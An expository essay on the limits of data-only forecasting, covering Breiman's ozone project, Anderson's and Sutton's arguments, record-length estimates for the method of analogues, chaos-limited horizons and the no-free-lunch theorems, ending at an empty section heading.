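# The limits of forecasting from data alone

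## The claim that enough data makes theory unnecessary

Forecasting means estimating something that nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's air quality, next month's sales or the course of an epidemic. Forecasters draw on records of the past and on theory about how the system works. Since about 2000, as records and computing power have grown, some scientists and writers have argued that forecasts can rely mostly or even entirely on the records. Others reply that good forecasts still need theory, knowledge of causes and openly stated assumptions. Both sides have evidence. Models trained on past weather now rival or beat models built on physics, while some very large data sets in other fields have disappointed the people who relied on them.

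### One forecast, two methods

In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for a project to forecast ozone in the Los Angeles Basin 12 hours ahead. Officials issued smog alerts in the morning, and earlier warnings would have been more useful because the highest alert level required children to stay off playgrounds and government workers not to drive to work. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes the project, on which Leo Breiman had worked as a consultant. The team collected seven years of hourly ozone levels and readings on more than 450 weather variables, and looked for a function that would predict the next day's ozone level from the weather up to that point. This was close to data-only forecasting, which means predicting from past records with a general-purpose method and no theory of the system. The team fitted large linear regressions, then used a procedure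 to remove the less useful variables.

A structural model instead forecasts from a description of how the parts of a system act on one another. Scientists knew roughly how the ozone formed. Car exhaust rises into the low atmosphere, an inversion layer (warm air lying over cooler air) traps it, and sunlight drives reactions that produce ozone two to three hours after the morning commute. A modeller would write equations for the exhaust coming in, the mixing of the air and the speed of the reactions, then measure present conditions and calculate later ozone levels. The equations determine the form of the answer, while records still help to set the rates and check the results.

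Breiman's team fitted its function to the first five years of data, the training data, and withheld the last two years to test the forecast. This test was needed because a function with enough adjustable parts can match past coincidences that will not recur, such as a run of smoggy Tuesdays. This is called overfitting, and its usual sign is a small error on the training data and a large one on the withheld data. The ozone project failed its test, with too many false alarms. Breiman thought the tools of the day were primitive and regretted that he could not try again with newer ones. The failure alone does not show whether a better algorithm, more years of readings or some explicit chemistry would have made the forecast succeed.

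The function had another weakness, which testing it on two withheld years from the same basin could not have exposed because traffic stayed much the same. Emissions in Los Angeles varied by only a few percent from one weekday to another, so the team could leave them out and predict ozone from the weather. If cleaner engines had then halved the exhaust, the function would have gone on predicting the old ozone levels, because nothing in its training data connected ozone with exhaust. Statisticians call such a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use a distribution shift. A city official also could not have used the function to estimate how much ozone would fall if half the commuters stayed at home. That requires a causal model, which predicts what would happen if somebody deliberately changed something. A structural model of the chemistry can make this estimate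 because exhaust is among its inputs, but the estimate will be wrong if the model's equations are wrong.

### The case for data

Breiman drew on his years of consulting to contrast two cultures in statistics. Both start from a picture of nature as a black box that turns input variables into responses. In what he called the data modelling culture, which he estimated included 98% of statisticians, the analyst assumes a formula for the inside of the box, fits its parameters and checks the fit. In the algorithmic culture, the other 2%, the analyst treats the inside as unknown, looks for any function that predicts the responses, and judges it by its accuracy on withheld cases. Breiman complained that statisticians who assume a formula learn about the formula and mistake it for nature. The usual checks give little protection against this mistake. When he simulated a curved relationship in seven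 dimensions, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

Breiman's best evidence came from random forests, a method that grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by majority vote. On a standard letter-recognition task, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the withheld cases and a forest 3.4%. A forest also ranked first on each of four data sets from an earlier contest among 18 classifiers. These are strong results for prediction when the withheld cases resemble the training cases. Breiman was open about that condition, noting that the theory behind such methods assumes that all cases come independently from one unknown distribution. He also relied on theory in his own work. To predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments), his group studied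 the chemical hallmarks of chlorine and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions. An algorithm then picked the useful questions to build a decision tree, which reached 95% accuracy.

Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, went much further in a 2008 essay called "The End of Theory". As *Data Science and the Art of Modelling* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2018) summarises his argument, he started from Google, which ranks web pages without any account of why one page is better than another. He argued that scientists with enough data can likewise analyse correlations instead of building models, and that they lose little by doing so because all models are wrong anyway.

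Anderson attributed a version of this claim to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, quoting him as saying that "increasingly you can succeed without" models. Norvig denied it in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, writing, "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about a similar sentence before publication, and he had corrected it. He remembered making a narrower point, that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer may as well learn one quickly from data so that a person doesn't have to spend a long time deriving it. According to Norvig, Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." Some scientists nonetheless took up the idea. Hosni and Vulpiani cite a 2015 paper in which the ecologist George Sugihara and his group offered "equation-free" forecasts of ecosystems, choosing the relevant variables by analysing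 time series.

Norvig set out his own view in 2009 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, written with his Google colleagues Halevy and Pereira. The paper used language as its example and argued that simple models with a great deal of data regularly beat elaborate models with less. A grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. Google had released word counts from a trillion words of web text, which was full of errors but a million times larger than the collection one of the three had used as a student. Translation programs of the time mostly memorised pairs of phrases, and their builders added general rules only where these worked better, as with dates.

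"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argues that, for many tasks, a billion or so examples include some form of almost everything that will turn up, so a program can use stored examples instead of rules. It cites a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and well with millions. The argument holds only to the extent that the data cover the cases that arise. People translate documents every day, so examples accumulate, whereas financial crises and new diseases are rare and differ from one another.

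In *The Bitter Lesson*, AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods with built-in human knowledge by a wide margin. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back.

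The history Sutton describes is hard to dismiss, but forecasting differs from some of his examples. A chess or Go program has the exact rules of the game, so it can play itself as many times as the computing budget allows. An economist has only one historical record to learn from and doesn't know the exact rules that produced it. Sutton also noted that modern vision networks still use convolution (applying the same operation across the whole image) and certain invariances. Those are assumptions, though much more general ones than a theory of edges or shapes.

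### The case for combining data with theory

The most direct reply to Anderson is *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (2017), by the philosopher Hykel Hosni and the physicist Angelo Vulpiani. They point to two assumptions that enthusiasts of data-only forecasting seldom state. The first, which they call analogy, is that similar premises lead to similar conclusions. The second, determinism, is that a system which has behaved in a certain way will go on doing so. They quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who observed that the same antecedents never recur in the real world, so a forecaster has to rely on *like* antecedents. Somebody must then decide what counts as like. The statistician Bruno de Finetti similarly held that treating two events as repetitions of one phenomenon is already a modelling assumption, and that the forecaster should acknowledge it. In practice, any record of feasible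 length may also lack an analogue, a past state close enough to the present one to serve as a guide.

Hosni and Vulpiani argue that the best forecasts come from a compromise between modelling and data, and that the right compromise differs by field. Their main example is the weather. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson proposed to forecast it by solving the equations of air flow. Some decades later John von Neumann and Jule Charney saw that these equations, though correct, were too detailed, because they also described fast waves that do not matter to the weather. Simplified equations without the fast waves could be solved in longer time steps and brought out the motions that mattered. Hosni and Vulpiani conclude from this that more data can make a forecast worse. But von Neumann and Charney removed detail from the equations and left the observations alone, so the example does not quite support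 that conclusion. It does show that somebody has to choose the right level of description, and that there is no fixed recipe for choosing it.

Their later paper adds a case from fishing. Umberto D'Ancona had catch statistics from three Adriatic ports for 1903 to 1923. The share of cartilaginous fish, which eat smaller fish, rose during the First World War, when boats did little fishing. The mathematician Vito Volterra, his future father-in-law, explained the rise with two equations, where *x* is the number of prey, *y* the number of predators, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants:

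dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

Prey multiply at rate *a* when left alone, predators die off at rate *c* without food, and the *xy* terms represent the meetings in which a predator eats its prey. The two populations balance at x = c/d for prey and y = a/b for predators. Fishing lowers *a* and raises *c* because it removes both kinds of fish. Halting fishing therefore shifts the balance towards more predators and fewer prey, the direction D'Ancona had found. The catch records contained the pattern, but Volterra needed the equations to work out what a change in fishing would do. However, he was explaining figures he had already seen, which is an easier test than forecasting new ones.

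Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016), in *Big data need big theory too*, reached much the same position from biology and medicine. They argued that learning algorithms fit curves, which may work well between the data points but fail beyond them, as they thought Google's overestimate of peak influenza had shown. A curve can also fail between the points when a system changes abruptly, just as height measurements at random spots on a golf course will probably miss the holes. They wanted theory to guide which data to collect, as it did in the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists went through petabytes of collision data with a prediction of what to look for. Their weather example is weaker because it compares the equations of air flow with averaging past records for the same calendar date, a weak baseline that modern learned models also beat easily.

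### Three claims in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that forecasting from data needs no assumptions, that general-purpose learning from large amounts of data predicts better than hand-built theory, and that successful prediction makes understanding unnecessary. Someone can hold one without the others, and evidence against one may not count against the rest.

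Almost no researchers on the data side believe that forecasts need no assumptions. Norvig gives the example of a coin that has come up heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses. To forecast "about 50%" for the next toss, a forecaster must assume that the future will resemble the past and that the result does not depend on, say, the price of gold. A proof that all learning needs assumptions would refute Anderson's version of the case but not Sutton's, because a neural network can depend on assumptions and still contain no theory of the weather or of speech.

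Whether general-purpose learning predicts better than the alternatives can differ between fields and change as methods improve. The opponents of 2001 agreed on this more than their tone suggested. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted that a purely empirical approach may be best for short-term economic forecasts and real-time flood forecasts. But he noted that many predictions concern conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Breiman agreed. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac, reported that the firm rebuilt some of its core models every 18 to 24 months because circumstances change. Yet a shift in conditions does not always ruin a learned forecast. One of Hoadley's large scorecards, fitted with little regard for textbook advice, still beat a smaller one on samples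 taken one, two and three years later.

Coveney once trained neural networks to predict how long cement slurries take to thicken. The method became a commercial product, and Coveney and colleagues concede that it succeeded, but they insist that it brought nobody closer to understanding the mechanism or finding new materials. Prediction can therefore be useful without understanding. Breiman wanted accuracy first and explanation afterwards, because he thought a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism. One of his own observations makes that harder to accept. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 equations that use five of them, and many may predict within 1% of the best while differing on which variables are important. How much this matters depends on the use. Bradley Efron remarked in another of the printed comments that the post office is happy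 with any method that reads addresses correctly, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment will do.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical results hold for every method that meets their premises, and no later algorithm can overturn them. But the premises also limit how useful the results are. A theorem about the worst case, or about an average over all conceivable problems, may have little bearing on real problems.

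Experiments on systems whose laws are known give researchers more control. A researcher simulates the equations, trains the learning method on the output alone, and compares its forecasts with what the simulation does next. The researcher can also vary the length of the record or the amount of noise to see which caused a failure. But simulated systems are usually cleaner than real ones, and the researcher has often chosen the right variables in advance.

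Tests on withheld real data compare methods on the same untidy cases. They overstate how well a method performs when the withheld cases come from the same time and place as the training data, so tests on later years or other places are more informative. Comparisons can also be biased because, as Efron warned, researchers find it easy to choose favourable examples or to tune an exciting new method more carefully than the dull old standard.

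Forecasts in actual use are tested against whatever happens, including people changing their behaviour because of the forecast. It is hard to work out why such a forecast succeeded or failed, because several things usually change at once and there is seldom a rival forecast on record for the same events. Companies also have reasons to publicise their successes and keep quiet about the rest.

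## How long a record must be before the past repeats itself

The simplest way to forecast without theory is to find a moment in the past that looked like the present and see what came next. Weather forecasters did roughly this until the First World War, relying on their memory of similar weather maps. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz later turned the practice into a mathematical procedure, the method of analogues. Because the method uses only the record, one can calculate how long the record must be, and Hosni and Vulpiani base much of their case against data-only forecasting on the result.

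### Forecasting by analogues

Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, describe the procedure for the easiest case, in which the forecaster can measure everything that matters about the system, exactly and at regular intervals. Each measurement gives the system's state, a list of numbers, and the record is a sequence of states x₁, x₂, …, x_M that ends with the present. The forecaster chooses a tolerance ε and searches the record for an earlier state x_k whose distance from x_M is at most ε. That state is the analogue. To forecast T steps ahead, the forecaster looks up what happened T steps after it:

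forecast of x_(M+T) = x_(k+T)

The search has to skip the most recent states, because this afternoon's weather usually resembles this morning's, but that similarity doesn't help predict tomorrow's. If there are several analogues, the forecaster can combine what followed each of them.

A perfect analogue, with ε = 0, would make forecasting trivial. In a deterministic system the present state fixes the future, so a system that returned exactly to an old state would repeat itself forever. Maxwell remarked that the same antecedents never recur, which holds for almost any system of interest. His *like* antecedents correspond to past states within ε of the present. Forecasting from them can fail in two ways. The record may contain no such state, or it may contain one whose future soon differs from the present's. Cecconi and colleagues argue that the first problem usually makes the method fail sooner,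 although popular accounts of chaos focus on the second.

### From recurrence to record length

In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a system with a bounded range of states will, from almost any starting point, come back as close as one likes to where it began, and do so infinitely often. A long enough record therefore always contains an analogue. The theorem gives no waiting time, but the mathematician Mark Kac later supplied one. Kac's lemma states that the average time between visits to a region A, counted in steps, is

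average return time = 1 / P(A)

where P(A) is the fraction of its time that the system spends in A. If a system spends a thousandth of its time in some region, it enters that region once every thousand steps on average. The lemma applies to ergodic systems, in which these long-run fractions are the same for almost every starting point.

What remains is to estimate P(A). Suppose that D independent numbers describe the state, that each varies over a range L, and that the system spreads its time evenly. One number lies within a given window of width ε for a fraction ε/L of the time. All D numbers lie within their windows together for a fraction (ε/L)^D. By Kac's lemma the average wait is the inverse of this, so the record must contain about

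M ≈ (L/ε)^D

states. For a precision of 5%, L/ε is 20. A system with D = 3 then needs 20³ = 8,000 states, or 22 years of daily measurements. With D = 7 it needs 20⁷ = 1.28 billion states, or about 3.5 million years. These are average waits. A record exactly as long as the average has about a 63% chance of containing a match, and a 95% chance takes a record three times as long.

D is often much smaller than the number of variables. Friction and other losses confine many systems to an attractor, a small subset of the conceivable states, and D is the dimension of that subset, which can be a fraction. Cecconi and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy atmosphere that Lorenz had devised, in which N variables sit around a circle of latitude. Each changes at the rate

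dX_n/dt = X_(n−1) (X_(n+1) − X_(n−2)) − X_n + F

where F is a steady forcing. With 21 variables the attractor had a dimension of about 3.1, and with 20 variables it had a dimension of about 6.6. Dimension normally rises with the number of variables. The reversal here is a quirk of the forcing, which the team chose because it shows that counting variables can mislead.

The formula does not depend on whether the system is chaotic. A chain of oscillators with unrelated frequencies is regular, yet its recurrence time grows in the same way with the number of oscillators. Ludwig Boltzmann had this effect in mind when he answered Ernst Zermelo's objection that a gas must eventually return to its initial state. He agreed that it would, but said that nobody could wait long enough to see it.

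### How far to trust the numbers

Hosni and Vulpiani give record lengths for the toy atmosphere that look inconsistent with the formula. For a precision of 1%, they report that about 100 states are enough when D is 3.1 and at least a billion are necessary when D is 6.6. With L/ε = 100, the bare formula gives 1.6 million and 16 trillion states.

Their numbers come from simulations by Cecconi's team, who measured precision as the distance between two full states divided by the size of the whole attractor, whereas L in the formula is the range of a single variable. More importantly, the formula describes only how fast the necessary record grows as the tolerance shrinks, and omits a constant factor that depends on the system and on how one measures distance. The simulations also stopped at ten million states, so the figure of a billion must be an extrapolation. The two record lengths therefore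 illustrate how much dimension matters, but they are not a rule for other systems.

Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, worked out the missing constant. If R is the typical distance between two states picked at random, the best analogue in a record of M independent states lies at an average distance of about

ρ R / M^(1/D)

In wind data from north-west France, ρ was typically between 0.4 and 0.7. If ρ is 0.5 and the tolerance is 5% of R, the record must contain 10^D states. That is 1,000 states for D = 3, or under three years of daily data, and ten million states for D = 7, or 27,000 years. The record for D = 7 is over a hundred times shorter than the formula gives without the constant, but it is still far longer than any weather archive.

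The same study examined five years of hourly winds over the sea around Brittany and found an average dimension of about 13. Since the wind changes little from one hour to the next, the 40,000 or so hours amounted to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent states. With those numbers, the formula puts the best analogue 20% to 40% as far away as a state picked at random. Doubling the record would bring it only 5% closer.

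Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, conclude that finding an analogue at 5% precision is practically impossible for a system with D = 6 or 7. That is true of daily weather but too strong as a general rule, because the time needed depends on how quickly the system produces new states. An electronic circuit that produced a thousand independent states a second would produce 1.28 billion in 15 days.

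### The atmosphere and the tides

Lorenz published his search for weather analogues in 1969. As Platzer and colleagues describe it, he used the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere, recorded twice a day for five years, or some 3,650 maps. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones." Lorenz preferred to forecast from equations, and wanted to use analogues to measure, from observations alone, how fast two similar states of the atmosphere drift apart. The lack of good matches made this measurement unreliable too. Large differences grow more slowly than small ones, so mediocre analogues make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

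In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that Lorenz would have had to wait about 10³⁰ years for two flow patterns that match to within observational error. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* quotes the estimate on the US government site climate.gov.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with Gammaitoni and Vulpiani's figure for the atmosphere's dimension, which they put "most likely" between 1,000 and 10,000. At 5% precision, a dimension of 1,000 would require about 10¹³⁰¹ states, whereas a record of 10³⁰ years of daily maps corresponds to a dimension of about 25. Van den Dool was matching maps of large-scale flow, which leave out most of what happens in the atmosphere. The relevant dimension therefore depends on the forecast, and a forecaster can lower it by asking for less detail or covering a smaller area.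 Present-day users of analogues do this by compressing the data to a few main patterns before they search, and they usually combine a few dozen analogues.

Compression also discards information that may matter later. The climate.gov article discusses analogue forecasts of ENSO, the cycle of warming and cooling in the tropical Pacific that includes El Niño. The six past cases chosen to match the current one developed in widely different ways. The article attributes this mainly to the small number of candidates, but also to the selection criteria, which always ignore something relevant.

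Tide tables are the standard example of successful forecasting from past data. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out equations for the tides, but nobody could use them directly for a particular harbour, because the coast and seabed are only partly known and hard to include in the calculation. According to Cecconi and colleagues, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin showed that adding together 10 or 20 regular oscillations reproduces the water level well. Past measurements at the harbour give the size of each oscillation. Kelvin and Darwin built a machine of gears and pulleys to do the sum, and ports used such machines until digital computers replaced them.

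Kelvin's procedure takes the frequencies of the tidal oscillations from the known motions of the Moon, Sun and Earth, and uses the record only to find their sizes and timing. Tide tables are therefore a better example of combining theory with data than of doing without theory. Hosni and Vulpiani count tide prediction among the few successes of the method of analogues, but Kelvin's procedure does not search for analogues.

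Analogues might still work for tides, because later analyses of tidal records found an effective dimension of only 3 or 4. Small eddies must add many dimensions, but they barely affect the water level. Cecconi and colleagues reproduced the effect by coupling five slow variables in the toy atmosphere to a larger set of small, fast ones. The whole system had a dimension of about 10, but the effective dimension fell to about 3 when they accepted matches too coarse to capture the fast variables. A mediocre analogue of the whole system can therefore still be useful for forecasting its slow variables.

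### When only one quantity is on record

So far the forecaster has been able to measure the full state. In practice there may be only a single series, such as the temperature at one station, and no list of what else matters. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that one series can be enough. The forecaster replaces the unknown state at time k with a list of recent values of the measured quantity u:

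(u_k, u_(k−1), …, u_(k−m+1))

If m is large enough, these lists form a faithful copy of the attractor, and the forecaster can look for analogues among them. This works because the hidden variables influence the measured variable, so the measured variable's recent history carries information about them. *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2020) suggests on heuristic grounds that m need only be the next whole number above D.

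Takens's theorem solves the problem of missing variables but not the problem of scarce analogues. The reconstructed attractor has the same dimension as the original, so the record has to be just as long. One rule of thumb for estimating the dimension D of an attractor from data is to use 42^D points, or 130 million for D = 5 and 5.5 billion for D = 6. Many researchers overlooked this in the 1980s, when such methods were fashionable, and published misleading results, some of them in important journals. The theorem also assumes that the system is deterministic and has a finite number of dimensions, which a forecaster who has only the series cannot verify.

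### What known equations change

A forecaster who has the right equations does not need the past to repeat itself, because the equations can be used to calculate the future from the present state. Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018) note in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* that the past record adds little in this case, and that the most useful step is to measure the present more accurately.

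Chaos now sets the limit. In a chaotic system a small starting error δ grows after time t to about δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast stays within a tolerance Δ until roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The formula holds as long as both δ and Δ are small.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, measured the growth rate using existing forecasts. The European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued forecasts every day for one to ten days ahead. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday, for example, came from the same equations but slightly different starting states. Lorenz compared such pairs over 100 days in the winter of 1980–81 to see how quickly the differences grew. Small errors in the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, roughly five and a half kilometres up, doubled in about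 2.4 days.

A doubling time of 2.4 days makes λ equal to 0.69/2.4, or 0.29 per day. If the starting height is wrong by 1 metre and the user can tolerate an error of 16 metres, the horizon is ln(16)/0.29, which is 9.6 days, or four doublings. Halving the starting error to 50 centimetres extends the horizon by one doubling time, 2.4 days.

The same formula applies to a forecast by analogue, where δ is the distance between the present and the analogue. With the bare estimate δ ≈ L/M^(1/D) from above, the horizon becomes

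T ≈ (1/λ) [ln(Δ/L) + (1/D) ln M]

Each doubling of the record therefore extends the forecast by only 1/D of the time errors take to double. If D is 13, as for the Brittany winds, and errors double every 2.4 days, a record twice as long would extend the forecast by less than five hours. To gain the more than two days that a forecaster with the equations gets from halving the starting error, someone relying on analogues would have to double the record 13 times, making it about 8,000 times longer.

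Forecasts made with equations do worse in practice than this comparison implies, for reasons Lorenz gave. Thunderstorms and smaller disturbances grow within hours or minutes, and no global network will ever observe them all. His earlier calculation suggested that, even with perfect observations of the large-scale weather, these small features would within a day or so produce large-scale errors as big as those then caused by inadequate observations. Halving the observational error would therefore extend the forecast by less than a full doubling time.

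The growth rate is also uncertain, because it comes from models. Estimates of the doubling time fell from five days in 1966 to three in 1969 and 2.4 in 1982 as models included more detail, and by the mid-1990s they had reached about a day and a half. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to the five-day estimate.

### When the equations are slightly wrong

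The horizon formula assumes perfect equations, and no structural model of the weather has those. A simple chaotic rule shows how much a small mistake can cost. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat:

x_(t+1) = 2x_t mod 1

Any error doubles at each step. Suppose the forecaster knows the starting value exactly but uses a rule that adds one millionth too much each time. The error after t steps is (2^t − 1) millionths, which first exceeds 0.1 at step 17. With the correct rule and a starting value wrong by one millionth, the error also first exceeds 0.1 at step 17. A small error in the rule therefore limits the forecast here as much as a starting error of the same size, but better measurements of the starting value cannot remove it.

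Lorenz used the ECMWF comparison to separate two kinds of error in a working model. The gap between two forecasts from the same equations comes only from their different starting states, while the gap between a forecast and the actual weather also comes from faults in the equations. Starting from a similar size, the second gap grew about twice as fast as the first. He concluded that better models could make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even if the one-day forecast did not improve. But he added that a more realistic model might show errors growing faster, which would leave less room for improvement than the comparison suggested.

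Faulty equations shortened the useful range of the forecasts but did not make them worthless. The damage also depends on what one wants to forecast. Hosni and Vulpiani (2020) discuss the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe turbulent flow. No simulation can follow the exact path of a turbulent fluid for long, but physicists trust the equations because they give good short-term forecasts and the right long-term averages and statistical patterns. Similarly, a model can correctly predict how many storms a winter brings even if it cannot predict next month's storms.

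### Richardson's forecast and the level of description

Richardson made the first attempt to calculate the weather from equations. He worked out a six-hour forecast by hand from observations taken on 20 May 1910, an international day of balloon soundings, and the result was badly wrong. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani call him "too accurate" because his equations still included fast waves. Small errors in the measured winds and pressures can set off large false waves of this kind in a calculation. Von Neumann and Charney later removed the fast waves by simplifying the equations. They and their colleagues also had faster numerical methods and an electronic computer, and in 1950 they published the first moderately successful 24-hour forecast by computer, using a single equation for the large-scale rotation of the air.

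Later weather models are further evidence against Hosni and Vulpiani's conclusion that more data can make a forecast worse. As computers improved over the following thirty years, meteorologists put the detail back. By 1980 the ECMWF model had 15 levels, moisture, mountains and much fuller equations than Charney's, and its forecasts reached ten days ahead instead of one. If Richardson's equations had been too accurate in themselves, restoring the detail should have made forecasts worse. The right level of detail depended on the computers, numerical methods and observations available at the time.

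In the method of analogues, a longer record brings the best match closer, but adding variables to the description of each state can do harm. It usually raises D, which makes good matches rarer in a record of the same length. Platzer and colleagues calculate that if 10,000 maps are just enough to find one good analogue in ten dimensions, a forecaster who wants 25 equally good ones has to cut the description to about six dimensions.

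### Learning without matching whole states

The calculation of record length is sound, but Hosni and Vulpiani draw a wider conclusion from it. They argue that without a theory, forecasting from data can only rely on time series and analogues, so every purely inductive approach must face the same exponential data requirement. Cecconi and colleagues are a little more careful, extending the result to any method that must wait for sequences of states to recur and to any analysis of time series "without any guess on the underlying dynamics". Kac's lemma gives the time until a whole state recurs. A method that learns how the parts of a state change need not wait for that, and even a modest guess about the dynamics may be enough for such a method to work.

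Forecasters of El Niño have long used one way around the problem. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a method that combines past patterns of sea surface temperature, each with its own weight, into a mixture that resembles the present more closely than any single past case does. The forecast then applies the same weights to what followed each case. This would be exact if the system were linear, meaning that a mixture of two states develops into the same mixture of their futures. About D suitably different past states would then be enough to reproduce any state, instead of 20^D. Oceans are not linear, but many systems are nearly linear over small differences. Some users of ordinary analogues exploit this by fitting a straight-line relation to the nearest few dozen, which corrects for the remaining differences between them and the present.

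Learning local rules reduces the amount of data needed even more. In Lorenz's toy atmosphere, the change at each point depends only on the values at that point and three of its neighbours, and the same rule applies at every point on the circle. A method that assumes this only has to learn a function of four numbers, and each snapshot of 20 variables provides 20 examples of it, so the full pattern around the circle never has to recur. Weather models learned from data similarly apply the same operations all over the globe, which is partly why decades of history are enough for them.

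Researchers can also recover the equations themselves. Baldovin and colleagues describe methods that search a list of candidate mathematical terms for the few that reproduce the observed rates of change. For the 20-variable toy atmosphere, a list of one constant, each variable and every product of two variables has 231 entries. A few hundred precise snapshots of the state and its rates of change should in principle be enough to fix the coefficients, whereas finding a close match takes a billion or more states. The method needs measurements of the whole state at short intervals, and it fails if the true terms are missing from the list. Researchers have nonetheless used it to reconstruct the dynamics of complicated fluid flows.

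In 2018 Baldovin's team thought that deriving equations automatically, without theory or intuition, was still far off. They cited a proof that the task is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Cecconi and colleagues cite the same proof to support their argument about record length. But NP-hardness concerns computing time in the worst case, so it doesn't settle how much data a forecaster needs for a system with simple, local laws.

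## Why learning from data needs assumptions

A method that recovers equations from snapshots can fail if its list of candidate terms is incomplete. Every other way of learning from data has a similar risk, because a finite record does not determine what comes next.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies the expectation that the future will resemble the past. Logic does not justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread will nourish people today and poison them tomorrow. Experience cannot justify it without circularity, because past regularities are evidence about the future only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past.

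In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman added that this expectation, even if justified, would not be enough to make a forecast. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Suppose the date is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Both patterns have held without exception, but someone who projects "green" expects the first emerald dug up next year to be green, while someone who projects "grue" expects it to be blue.

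Numbers behave the same way. If a record shows 1, 2, 3 and 4 on days 1 to 4, the formula *t* fits it and predicts 5 for day 5. But so does

t + c(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)

for any number *c*, because the added term is zero on each of the four days. On day 5 this formula gives 5 + 24c, so a suitable *c* produces any prediction at all. A longer record only makes the product longer. Nearly everyone would choose the formula *t*, but the record alone gives no reason to. In machine learning, the assumptions that make a method prefer some patterns over others that fit equally well are its inductive bias.

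### A proof with three days of weather

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, express the problem as a statement about averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. The same proof works for weather. Suppose that each of three days is either dry (D) or rainy (R), and that a forecaster predicts each day knowing only the days before it. One possible rule, persistence, is to predict D on the first day and then repeat the previous day's weather. A contrary rule also starts with D but then predicts the opposite of the previous day's weather. The weather can take eight courses:

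| Actual weather | Mistakes by persistence | Mistakes by the contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 0 | 2 |
| DDR | 1 | 1 |
| DRD | 2 | 0 |
| DRR | 1 | 1 |
| RDD | 2 | 2 |
| RDR | 3 | 1 |
| RRD | 2 | 2 |
| RRR | 1 | 3 |

Each rule gets one sequence entirely right and one entirely wrong, makes one mistake in each of three sequences, and makes two mistakes in each of the other three. Both rules therefore make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions.

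Every other rule has the same score. A rule must make a prediction in seven situations: when there is no record yet, after each of the two possible one-day records, and after each of the four possible two-day records. With two possible predictions in each situation, there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Whatever a rule predicts in a given situation, one outcome makes it right and the other makes it wrong. Each of the eight possible patterns of hits and misses therefore occurs in exactly one of the eight weather sequences.

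Wolpert proved the general result for classification, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples and then labels new cases. If there are two labels and every possible way of assigning them counts equally, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on cases outside its training data. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this view, choosing the method that performs best on held-out data has no more formal justification than choosing the worst.

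Critics soon objected to counting every possibility equally. In the table, two dry days are followed by a third dry day in one sequence and by rain in another. Giving these sequences equal weight assumes that the first two days provide no information about the third. Over 100 days, about 96% of all possible sequences contain between 40 and 60 rainy days, so a forecaster who weighted them equally would be almost certain, before seeing any data, that any given place was not a desert. In 1995 Rao and two colleagues described equal weighting as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible.

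Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must show that it suits the real world. He did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weights and has not done so. They replace his conclusion with a weaker one that needs no weights: any algorithm whose only input is data performs badly in some situation where another such algorithm performs well. For example, persistence gets RDR entirely wrong, while other rules get it entirely right.

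This weaker result is enough to refute the claim that forecasting from data needs no assumptions, but it does not show that any particular algorithm is unreliable on the problems people face in practice.

### Guarantees that depend on a model

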